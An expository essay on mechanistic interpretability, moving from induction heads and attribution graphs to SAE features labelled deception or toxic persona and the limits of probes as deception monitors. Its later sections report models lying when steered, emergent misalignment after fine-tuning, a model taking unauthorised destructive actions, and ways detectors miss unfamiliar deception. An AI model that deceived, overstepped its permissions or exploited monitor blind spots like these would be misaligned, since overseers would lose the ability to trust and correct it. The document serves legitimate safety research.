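In the first layer, an activation contains only the token itself and perhaps its position, so the score for "lamp" and "seven" is the same in every passage, apart from the effect of position, like an entry in a table of word pairs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers overcome this limitation. A *previous-token head* adds information about the previous token to each token's activation. An *induction head* in a later layer compares the current token with this added information, attends to the token where the two match,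 and makes that token more likely to come next.

| Token | Information from the previous-token head | Matches the current token, "lamp"? |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | None | No |
| seven | "lamp" came before | Yes |
| frog | "seven" came before | No |
| lamp (current) | "frog" came before | No |

The induction head therefore copies "seven". In "lamp frog seven lamp", it would copy "frog" instead. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so the heads "are not memorizing a fixed table of n-gram statistics" (an n-gram is a short run of consecutive tokens).

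To test for induction heads, Olsson and colleagues give a model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A head passes if, during the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and makes that token more likely. In small attention-only models, researchers have also traced both steps in the weights. In larger models, Olsson and colleagues rely on the test alone, which shows that a head copies but not how it finds the right token.

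They followed 34 transformers through training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text, which they measured by comparing the loss on a passage's 500th token with the loss on its 50th. They argue that induction heads produce most of this improvement. Their evidence is causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones.

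### What the passages reveal about a head

The passages that most activate an induction head contain many repeated names and phrases, so a reader might describe the head as responding to repetition. That description would be correct, but ordinary text cannot show that the head relies on the repetition. When "New York" appears for the second time in a passage, "York" can be predicted from the first mention or from how often it follows "New" in the training data. Only unfamiliar pairs of tokens can distinguish these two explanations.

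*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows an attention head's activity across a broad collection of text, including which token attends to which. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, heads in early layers often copy literally, as in the example above. One head in a middle layer is most active on "gleam" in a poem that has not used the word before. The head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copies the line break, so it matches rhyming sounds instead of identical tokens. Someone who saw only that the head was active on "gleam" might mistake it for a detector of words about light.

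Sometimes even knowing both tokens barely helps explain why a head attends from one to the other. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which suggests that the head responds to a mismatch between places. An induction head also depends on information that isn't visible in the token itself, since the activation at "seven" stores the fact that "lamp" came before it.

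### Repeating "Aunt Sally"

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, looked for both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". The score between two tokens is a product of their activations x and y with a table of weights M. If an SAE writes each activation as a sum of feature directions, x = Σ aᵢdᵢ and y = Σ bⱼdⱼ, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, plus some terms for the SAE's errors and constants:

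xᵀMy = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ (dᵢᵀMdⱼ)

The largest terms show which features made the head attend where it did. At "Sally", features for first names matched features for titles on the first "Aunt", and heads copied to "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", heads attended to "Sally" because of features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. So the model performs both steps, but here it matches partly by category.

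Kamath and colleagues then weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the calculation of attention weights for 3% to 10% of the heads. They didn't change the vectors that the heads would copy from "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts, which could also have come from a table of the words that usually follow "Aunt". This is good evidence, though from only one prompt, that the copying depends on those features.

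### Replacing each head with its average

To measure how much a model's predictions depend on computation of this sort, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced attention heads with their own averages over a corpus. For a given head, let Wₛₜ be the average weight that a current token s gives to t in passages where t is present. Let μₜ be the average of the vectors that the head computes from t. In a new passage, the replacement rescales the averages for the tokens that are present so that they add up to 1, and outputs

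ẑ = Σₜ (Wₛₜ / Σᵤ Wₛᵤ) μₜ

where both sums run over the tokens in the passage.

Suppose that the current token is "lamp" and the averages are 0.06 for "seven", 0.03 for "frog" and 0.01 for "lamp" itself, counting both occurrences of "lamp" together. After rescaling, they become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These weights are the same for "lamp seven frog lamp" and "lamp frog seven lamp", because the formula does not depend on the order of the tokens. An averaged head therefore cannot attend to "seven" in the first sequence and to "frog" in the second, as an induction head does.

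Unlike a word count, the average depends on the trained model as well as the text. Two heads in one model can have very different averages on the same text, and each head's averages change during training.

Adler and colleagues made the replacement in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 points in each model's training. They replaced every head, but only where the current token was one of the 1,000 most common, which covered 65% of positions. The results were much the same when they used the 4,000 most common tokens, which covered 80% of positions.

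Until about step 100 of training, the replacement changed the loss on new text by only a few thousandths of a nat, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. By then the loss had fallen by more than 3 nats, enough to make the correct token about 20 times as probable (e³ ≈ 20). From about step 128, the model with averaged attention did worse than the original, and the gap grew sharply from step 1,000 to step 2,000, when induction heads form in Pythia. The gap opened after the same number of training tokens in all three models, although the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest. At the end of training, the larger models had lower losses when run normally, but all three had similar losses with averaged attention, so most of the benefit of size depends on something the averages leave out.

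The early agreement shows that, early in training, a model's predictions barely depend on the order of the earlier tokens, so an explanation from word counts should work best at this stage. It does not show that attention had learned the statistics of the text. In the untrained models, a head's weights differed between tokens by a factor of only about 1.5, as random numbers would produce, and the averages hardly changed before step 128. Replacing the heads had so little effect because they were not yet selecting anything. Meanwhile, the models were learning in their token vectors and in the layers that process each token separately.

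Adler and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt in two other trained models to check what the averages leave out. The table shows how much the next-token loss rose when they averaged the attention and, separately, when they shuffled the earlier tokens.

| Prompt | GPT-2, averaged | GPT-2, shuffled | Gemma 2 2B, averaged | Gemma 2 2B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with a repeated part | 9.19 | 7.09 | 14.01 | 5.03 |
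| Five examples of a task, then a new case | 9.90 | 5.86 | 18.02 | 6.33 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.36 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.72 |
| Random tokens without repetition | −0.82 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.21 |

A rise of 9.19 nats makes the correct token about 10,000 times less probable, so GPT-2 loses nearly all its ability to copy when its attention is averaged. Gemma's results are harder to interpret because averaging also raised its loss by 2.00 nats on random tokens with nothing to copy, almost as much as on web text. Some of the increase must therefore come from something other than lost copying, perhaps because random sequences are so unlike the corpus that supplied the averages. Shuffling had almost no effect on those sequences, so it is a cleaner measure of lost copying in Gemma.

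### Word counts in place of attention

Since word counts can predict the static arrangement of months and years, they might also predict how a model's layers change a token's activation. Adler and colleagues tested this by predicting each common token's average activation at every layer. They started from the token's input vector and applied the model's own weights, using each head's average attention instead of its attention in any one passage. For the co-occurrence baseline, they replaced the average attention with how often two words occur within five words of each other. For a second baseline, they ran each token through the model without any context. The table gives the cosine similarity between predicted and true activations, averaged over layers, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

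| Source of the attention weights | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Word co-occurrence | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| None, token on its own | 0.797 | 0.686 |

Of the alternatives that Adler and colleagues tried, co-occurrence came closest to average attention in these two models, and they conclude that it reproduces much of the effect. That conclusion seems generous, because a token on its own already does nearly as well. Co-occurrence closes only 34% of the remaining gap in GPT-2 and 26% in Gemma. Its results also depend partly on training, since everything in the model except the attention weights is still learned. In Qwen-3-14B, a larger model, co-occurrence did worse than the token on its own, but a numerical instability makes that result hard to interpret.

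### Heads that depart from their averages

The averages can also help find heads whose behavior depends on the particular passage. Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by how far their output for each type of token differed from the prediction. The top 20 included three induction heads, which scored at least 0.90 on the repeated-sequence test, and five heads that earlier research had found to copy names. Another five copied information about a token's position in the text, so a high rank does not always mean that a head copies content.

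The previous-token heads that make induction possible ranked near the bottom. They attend one token back, whatever the tokens are. The ranking averages a head's output over many passages before comparing it with the prediction, and a previous-token head's average output depends only on which tokens usually come before the current one. Someone who kept only the high-ranking heads would therefore find the second step of induction but miss the first.

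In Pythia 160M, the size of a head's departure did not correlate significantly with its induction score up to step 256. The correlation was 0.37 at step 512 and reached 0.71 as the induction heads formed. This links the growing gap in the loss to particular heads but does not show that they cause it.

Adler and colleagues also tested whether these departures affect a model's output. They gave Gemma 2 2B examples of a task, such as "hot: cold" for antonyms, and selected the ten heads that departed most from their averages. They then added the sum of those departures to the activation for a new word, presented without examples. Gemma gave the right antonym 76% of the time, but the same procedure produced the right capital only 1% of the time. When they used interventions to choose the heads, accuracy on capitals was 91%. Ranking heads by their departures can help researchers choose which to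 test, but it misses heads that matter for some tasks.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have learned a direct association between the two cities, or it might first identify the state. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated this with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

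1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to stand in for the layers that process each token separately. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and keep its attention weights fixed. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original layer's, add an error term to make up the difference. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
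3. Calculate the direct influence of each active feature on each later one. Because the attention weights are fixed, this is simply the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a connection weight.
4. Remove the features and connections that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, which are the features, tokens, error terms and outputs in the graph.

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", so it adds 2 to that feature's input. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.2 and an error term adds 0.3, the total input is 3.5, and "Texas" accounts for 57% of it.

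The researchers labelled each feature mainly by reading passages in which it was active. For more abstract features, they also looked at the tokens the feature promoted and its connections to other features. They then grouped features that seemed to play the same role on this prompt, so "Texas" names a group of features. One of them is active on text about law and government in Texas, but only the connection to Texas seems to matter here.

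In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features. These combine with "say a capital" features to activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The shortcut is the sort of association you would expect from counting which words appear together.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The two groups therefore contribute different parts of the answer.

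In the most informative test, they asked the same question about Oakland and found a group of "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The answer would have stayed "Austin" if the "Texas" features had only reflected the subject of the text, and it might have been "Los Angeles" if the "California" features had simply promoted words that often occur near "California". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, although some needed stronger changes.

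### How far to trust the graph

Attribution graphs describe the replacement model, which may produce the same output through a different mechanism. On prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions, the replacement for an 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction only 50% of the time when run without error terms or fixed attention. With both included, the outputs match by construction, so Ameisen and colleagues compared how the same change affected each model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

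The Dallas result does not depend on that comparison, because Lindsey and colleagues made the swap in the original model. But they suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual strength, values the features never have in normal use. The method also guarantees some of the predicted effects of one feature on another, so the researchers regard changes in the model's answer as the best evidence.

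Error terms feed into the graph, but nobody can say what they represent or what produced them. A researcher can still find the path through "Texas", though error terms may conceal other paths. In a different case, Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not find out why the model refused.

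Fixing the attention weights leaves another gap. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the original kind of graph shows only that "Sally" features lead to the output "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier "Sally" token, which is the part of induction that most needs explaining. Kamath and colleagues developed their method to fill this gap. Similarly, the Dallas graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads moved it.

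Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose which of those successes to publish. We therefore can't infer from the Dallas example how often models answer in two steps. This selection matters less for the claim about this one prompt, because the researchers labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of the interventions.

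### When a label becomes part of a mechanism

The labels could have been wrong. While studying two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. They had thought, from the passages alone, that it detected any sum ending in 5. The passages fitted both labels because every such problem has a sum ending in 5. They discovered the mistake by testing all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Of these, 1,000 end in 5, but only 200 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in either order.

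Researchers can't list every sentence about Texas this way, but they can vary the prompt. For the Dallas question in Gemma 2 2B, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to write four or five prompts with the same structure but different names. If a feature represents Texas and not just Dallas, it should stay active when "Houston" replaces "Dallas" and become inactive when "Oakland" does.

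A correctly labelled feature may have no effect on the answer. *ADAG* (2026) applies an automatic version of the method to a similar Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Many groups in the graph have labels that mention other states and their capitals, but most of them hardly affect the output. Steering the group labelled "western state capitals" left the probability of "Austin" at 96.5%. Steering "Dallas Texas" reduced it to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Steering "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" 93.4% of the time, as if it had identified the state but skipped the step to the capital. All three labels seem relevant to the question, but only the interventions show which groups the answer depends on.

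The label "Texas" in Claude 3.5 Haiku also began as a description of the passages where the features are active, and those passages still provide evidence that the swap cannot. The "California" features came from a prompt about Oakland, so the answer "Sacramento" alone would fit the label "Oakland" just as well. The wider range of text where these features are active supports "California". The swap shows that the model uses the features to choose which capital to name, and suppressing the "Dallas" features shows that they activate the "Texas" features. The label "Texas" therefore now identifies a step the model uses to get from the question to the answer. This evidence does not explain how the model's weights combine "Texas" with "capital" to produce "Austin", or how training produced the features.

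## Features labelled deception or harmful persona

Mislabelling a "deception" feature could lead a developer to trust a model that lies or distrust one that doesn't, whereas mislabelling the "Texas" features would have made the diagram of one prompt wrong. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported "deception" features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time.

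"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes SAEs with up to 34 million features, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To find safety-relevant features, the researchers wrote prompts on a subject, such as AIs that pretend to be good, and kept the features that were active on all of these prompts but not on contrasting ones. They then steered the model by holding a feature at several times its highest observed value.

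| Label | Typical passages | Effect of holding the feature at five times its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy or discreetness | Covert operations, anonymous donations | The model plans to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Sycophantic praise | Flattery of emperors and tsars | The model hails the user as a genius for inventing "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Unsafe code | Programs with security flaws | The model writes a program that overruns its memory |

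The passages that most activate these features describe the conduct of people and companies, although the labels sound like descriptions of the model's own conduct. For example, a feature labelled "treacherous turns" is most active on text about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market, or a prosecutor who breaks a promise after getting a confession. None of the passages shown is about an AI. A model has to track who is betraying whom to predict such text, whether or not it ever betrays anyone. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different, and that the existence of these features alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

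The steering results don't remove this problem, because the feature never reaches five times its maximum in normal use. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for slurs at 20 times its maximum, the model wrote racist text. They describe such steering as forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" also examines a false statement that the model makes without steering. When asked to forget a word, Claude 3 Sonnet says that it has, although a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its context. A feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas was among those active just before the reply. Holding this feature at twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and admit that it could not forget it. A search limited to features labelled "deception" would have missed this feature.

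### Text about deception and models that deceive

A model processing a web page isn't addressing anyone, so it can't be deceiving anyone. Top-activating examples from web text therefore can't show whether a feature responds to deception as a topic or to deception by the model. We need cases where only one is present, as in this invented example.

| | The text is about deception | The text is about something else |
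|---|---|---|
| The model deceives the user | It gives a false summary of a fraud trial | It says a file is safe after deleting it |
| The model is honest | It gives an accurate summary of the trial | It gives a recipe for bread |

A feature for deception as a subject would be active on both summaries of the trial. A feature for the model's own deception would be active on the false summary and the false statement about the deleted file. The two features would therefore differ only on the accurate summary and the statement about the file.

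Collecting real cases of deception is harder than the table suggests, because a false statement isn't enough to show deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives several examples of false statements that may not be deceptive. A model may be wrong about an event that happened after its training data ended. Developers can also train a model to produce a false sentence in response to a trigger, and that sentence need not have much to do with what the model otherwise treats as true. When a model writes fiction, its statements arguably aren't false at all.

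Researchers often get around this by instructing a model to be honest or deceptive and training a probe to tell the two conditions apart. As a control for this method, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted replies that made no claim about the fact in question, so there was no lie under either instruction. The probes still distinguished the two conditions, so they could do well by detecting the instruction alone.

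How well this shortcut works depends on how obedient the model is. If both instructions are equally common and d is the rate at which the model lies under each, a detector that reads only the instruction is right about lying at the rate

½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

If a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 85% of the time when told to deceive, a detector that only identifies which instruction the model received will be right about lying 90% of the time, provided the two instructions are equally common.

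*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tests SAE features on a model that lies without being directly told to. In a game with hidden roles, Llama 3.3 70B claimed to be a harmless "Snail" when it was the "Slugmaster". The researchers searched for features whose automatic labels mentioned deception, such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and turned them down as far as the tool allowed. The model still lied, and turning the features up didn't stop it either.

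This is compatible with the result for the secrecy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Raising a feature can show that it can make the model lie, while lowering it tests whether the model needs it in order to lie. The Llama features may have had the wrong labels, or the model may have had other ways to produce the same lie.

### Bad advice and a "toxic persona"

OpenAI's researchers on harmful personas started from a change in behaviour and labelled the features last. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. (Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset.) In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance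 and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly with "Rob a bank" and "Start a Ponzi scheme".

Wang and colleagues measured misalignment as the share of answers to 44 questions that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They measured the average activity of 2.1 million SAE features on the 44 questions, before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased.
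2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. They adjusted the steering strength for each of the 40 so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and selected the ten features with the strongest effect.
4. They read the passages that activated those ten features.

The feature with the strongest effect, #10, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the examples of a German pilot laughing about bombing a town, a schemer in fan fiction and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. In conversations with chatbots, the feature is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature.

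The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers overall and in tests of two particular kinds of misbehaviour.

| Version of GPT-4o | Overall | Power-seeking | Illegal recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered up with "toxic persona" | 57 | 68 | 54 |
| Steered up with "sarcastic advice" | 43 | 63 | 76 |
| Steered up with "sarcasm/satire" | 38 | 78 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned on obviously bad health advice | 60 | 67 | 96 |
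| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 20 | 33 | 14 |

Raising the toxic persona feature produced almost as much misalignment overall as training on bad health advice, but it did not make the model's answers less factually accurate. Raising the "sarcasm/satire" feature did reduce accuracy, so no single feature accounts for everything that bad advice teaches the model. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment. OpenAI reports that this almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well on the one trained on bad legal advice.

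### Why this is stronger evidence than the label

The passages alone would have supported several labels for feature #10, including "war stories", "offensive language" and "quotations". None of these labels would have led a reader to predict that the feature controls what GPT-4o says about making money. Wang and colleagues selected the feature for its effect on behaviour, so that effect doesn't depend on whether they described the passages correctly.

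Lowering the feature's activity in the fine-tuned models is particularly informative because it reverses an increase that fine-tuning caused on the same questions.

Wang and colleagues also tested why training on bad advice strengthens the feature. They steered the original model with it and measured the loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of bad advice but rose on nearly every dataset of good advice. Strengthening this one feature is therefore enough to make the model better at predicting bad advice, which helps explain why training on bad advice strengthens it. They propose that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and that strengthening a malicious one to fit bad advice about cars also brings out that character's other behaviour.

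Calling the feature a "persona" feature requires separate evidence. The researchers collected jailbreaks and separated those that ask the model to play a lawless character from those that use other tricks. They measured how well the feature identified the lawless-character jailbreaks by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The feature scored 0.96 when distinguishing them from ordinary prompts and 0.93 when distinguishing them from other jailbreaks. This supports the label "persona" over "offensive language", although the two probably overlap.

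The experiments don't show the steps by which the feature turns a question about money into a suggestion to rob a bank. Steering strong enough to cause misalignment also makes some answers incoherent or cuts them short, and OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument". *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steers openly available Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in both directions, and other researchers can examine those steps in these models.

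### Causes with harmless labels

Ranking features by how much their activity rises can miss important causes, since a feature can become more active without affecting the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked features by an estimate of their effect. For a feature with direction d, they estimate how much the loss on a given answer would rise if the activation a had only its average extent along d:

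δ ≈ −(g · d) ((a − ā) · d)

Here ā is the average activation, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes. If, for example, the activation extends 3 units further along d than average, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2, then δ is 0.6. A feature scores zero if it is no more active than usual or if its activity has no effect on the loss. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared each feature's score for bad answers with its score for acceptable answers to the same prompts.

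The researchers applied the method to a model trained on bad health advice and to another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The method ranked the same feature first in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Its top-activating examples are long political arguments, which GPT-5 described as covering civic policy and ideological conflict. Steering with it produces aggressive and often violent text, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. Searching the feature descriptions for "misalignment" or "sycophancy" would have missed the feature that contributed most to both.

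Training on bad advice also weakens some features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that lost the most activity responds most strongly to instructional and explanatory passages. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every fine-tuned model. Restoring several other weakened features had a similar but smaller effect. One of these responds most strongly to death notices and expressions of remorse. Lowering such features in the original model often did little harm, so OpenAI thinks they protect against misalignment rather than cause it. A developer who monitored only the harmful persona features would miss the loss of this protection.

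### Features against simple probes

A feature that causes bad behaviour may still be a poor detector of it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts, then used another 3,850 from different collections, including new jailbreaks, to see how well each detector worked on unfamiliar text. Some prompts put harmful text inside a harmless request, such as a request to count its words, so a detector couldn't rely on the subject alone.

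A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. The SAE also loses relevant information, since probes trained on its reconstruction of the activations did worse on the unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the activations themselves.

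Marks objected that this doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. Even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a detector limited to a few of them if harmful intent, as the dataset defines it, isn't a simple combination of those concepts. The objection limits what the result shows about SAEs, but a developer who wants to catch harmful requests still has good reason to use the probe.

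Results for deception are similar. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that SAE features in Gemma 2 27B gave no clear improvement over raw activations, except in some tests where the model was under pressure to cause harm. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a more successful detector that combines 1,598 features chosen because their descriptions contain words such as "lie" or "deceit". On data like its training data, it caught most lies while flagging only 0.1% of honest answers. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag over 10% of honest answers. The descriptions were therefore useful for selecting a large group of features, but a classifier trained on labelled lies had to set each feature's weight.

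Smith and colleagues found SAEs more useful for checking their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets.

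Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team wrote in the exchange with Marks that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. Peng, Movva and colleagues likewise recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones. If a researcher already knows the concept and has labelled examples, a probe can learn it directly. OpenAI's persona study had no such examples at the start because nobody knew that a feature for villains was involved. Even when Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, feature #10 came 58th out of 2.1 million, high enough for someone reading down the list to find it.

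### Features in system cards

Developers now cite such features in system cards, the testing reports released with new models. Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features affected the model's behaviour, much as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, features related to concealment and manipulation were active in incidents where early versions of the model took unauthorised actions.

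The card also describes a use closer to discovery, in which Anthropic sampled transcripts during training and flagged them using features for deception, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Section 4b* summarises this monitoring. These flags can be useful even if they are often wrong, because someone can check them by reading the transcripts.

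Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In its June 2026 system card for the model, Anthropic writes that its analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. But a feature for wrongdoing could be active simply because the transcript now describes wrongdoing. To show that the model's own conduct matters, Anthropic would need to compare the feature's activity in these cases with its activity when the model reads about someone else doing the same thing. Whether "aware" is the right word also depends on what gives a feature's label its meaning.

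### What each safety claim needs

People use these features to support four different claims. Each needs more evidence than the one above it, or a different kind.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model represents deception | The feature follows deception across different wordings and subjects, and does so better than word counts or an untrained network would |
| This feature causes deception | Raising it increases deception and lowering it reduces deception, in ordinary contexts and more than other features do at equal strength |
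| This feature detects deception in deployment | Known rates of hits and false alarms on the kind of text the model meets in use, and an estimate of how common deception is there |
| If this feature is inactive, there is no deception | The evidence for detection, plus a reason to think that the model cannot deceive without activating the feature |

Showing that a feature causes a behavior does not show that it reliably detects that behavior. There is good evidence that feature #10 causes misalignment, but a model could give a particular harmful answer for some other reason. A feature could also detect deception reliably without affecting it, as a barometer does with the weather.

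Feature #10 could give early warning of a bad fine-tuning dataset, but this doesn't show that it can pick out which of a model's answers are deceptive. Among the models that Wang and colleagues compared, the rise in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while misalignment on the 44 questions was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

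### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a "deception" feature is active in 95% of the conversations in which a model deceives someone and in 2% of the others. It sounds like a good detector. Suppose also that the model deceives someone in one conversation in 1,000. In 100,000 conversations, there are 100 deceptive ones, and the feature is active in 95 of them. It is also active in 2% of the 99,900 honest ones, which is 1,998. The chance that an active feature indicates deception is therefore

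95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

The feature is still a useful filter, because anyone who reads those 2,093 conversations will find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. But it isn't enough to support a conclusion about any single conversation. For half of the flagged conversations to be deceptive, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.095%, some 21 times lower than it is.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most falsification when its false alarm rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified statements with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. These false alarm rates are per turn, and agents often take many turns. If errors were independent, a 2% rate would give at least one false alarm in 33% of honest transcripts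 with 20 turns (1 − 0.98²⁰).

### When the kind of text changes

Hit rates and false alarm rates hold only for text similar to the text researchers measured them on. The next table gives invented rates for different kinds of text, keeping the share of deceptive conversations at one in 1,000.

| Conversations | Active if deceptive | Active if honest | Alarms that are right | Deceptive conversations missed, out of 100 |
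|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the test data | 95% | 2% | 4.5% | 5 |
| Mostly about crime novels and fraud | 95% | 10% | 0.9% | 5 |
| With an unfamiliar kind of deception | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 98 |

A feature that partly tracks deception as a topic will raise many more false alarms when the user is a novelist or a fraud investigator. A developer would notice, because the number of alarms would rise about fivefold. With an unfamiliar kind of deception, the total would fall only from 2,093 to 2,000, so the developer would have almost no sign that the detector had stopped working.

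This is why the claim about an inactive feature is the weakest. On familiar text, only 5 of the 97,907 conversations without an alarm are deceptive, or about 0.005%, but that rate is low mostly because 99.9% of all the conversations were honest to begin with. The feature's contribution depends on its hit rate, which researchers can measure only on kinds of deception they already know about. If the hit rate falls to 2%, the chance of deception when the feature is inactive is one in 1,000, the same as it was before anyone checked the feature.

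Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people instead of by a model, and some versions gave misaligned answers that were often slightly incoherent. One advised a user to urinate on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance" over a neighbour. The researchers' main feature, #10, was almost inactive in these models, and they think a different process was responsible. Someone who relied on that feature would have declared the models safe. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of SAE features is incomplete, so a model could deceive using something that isn't on the list.

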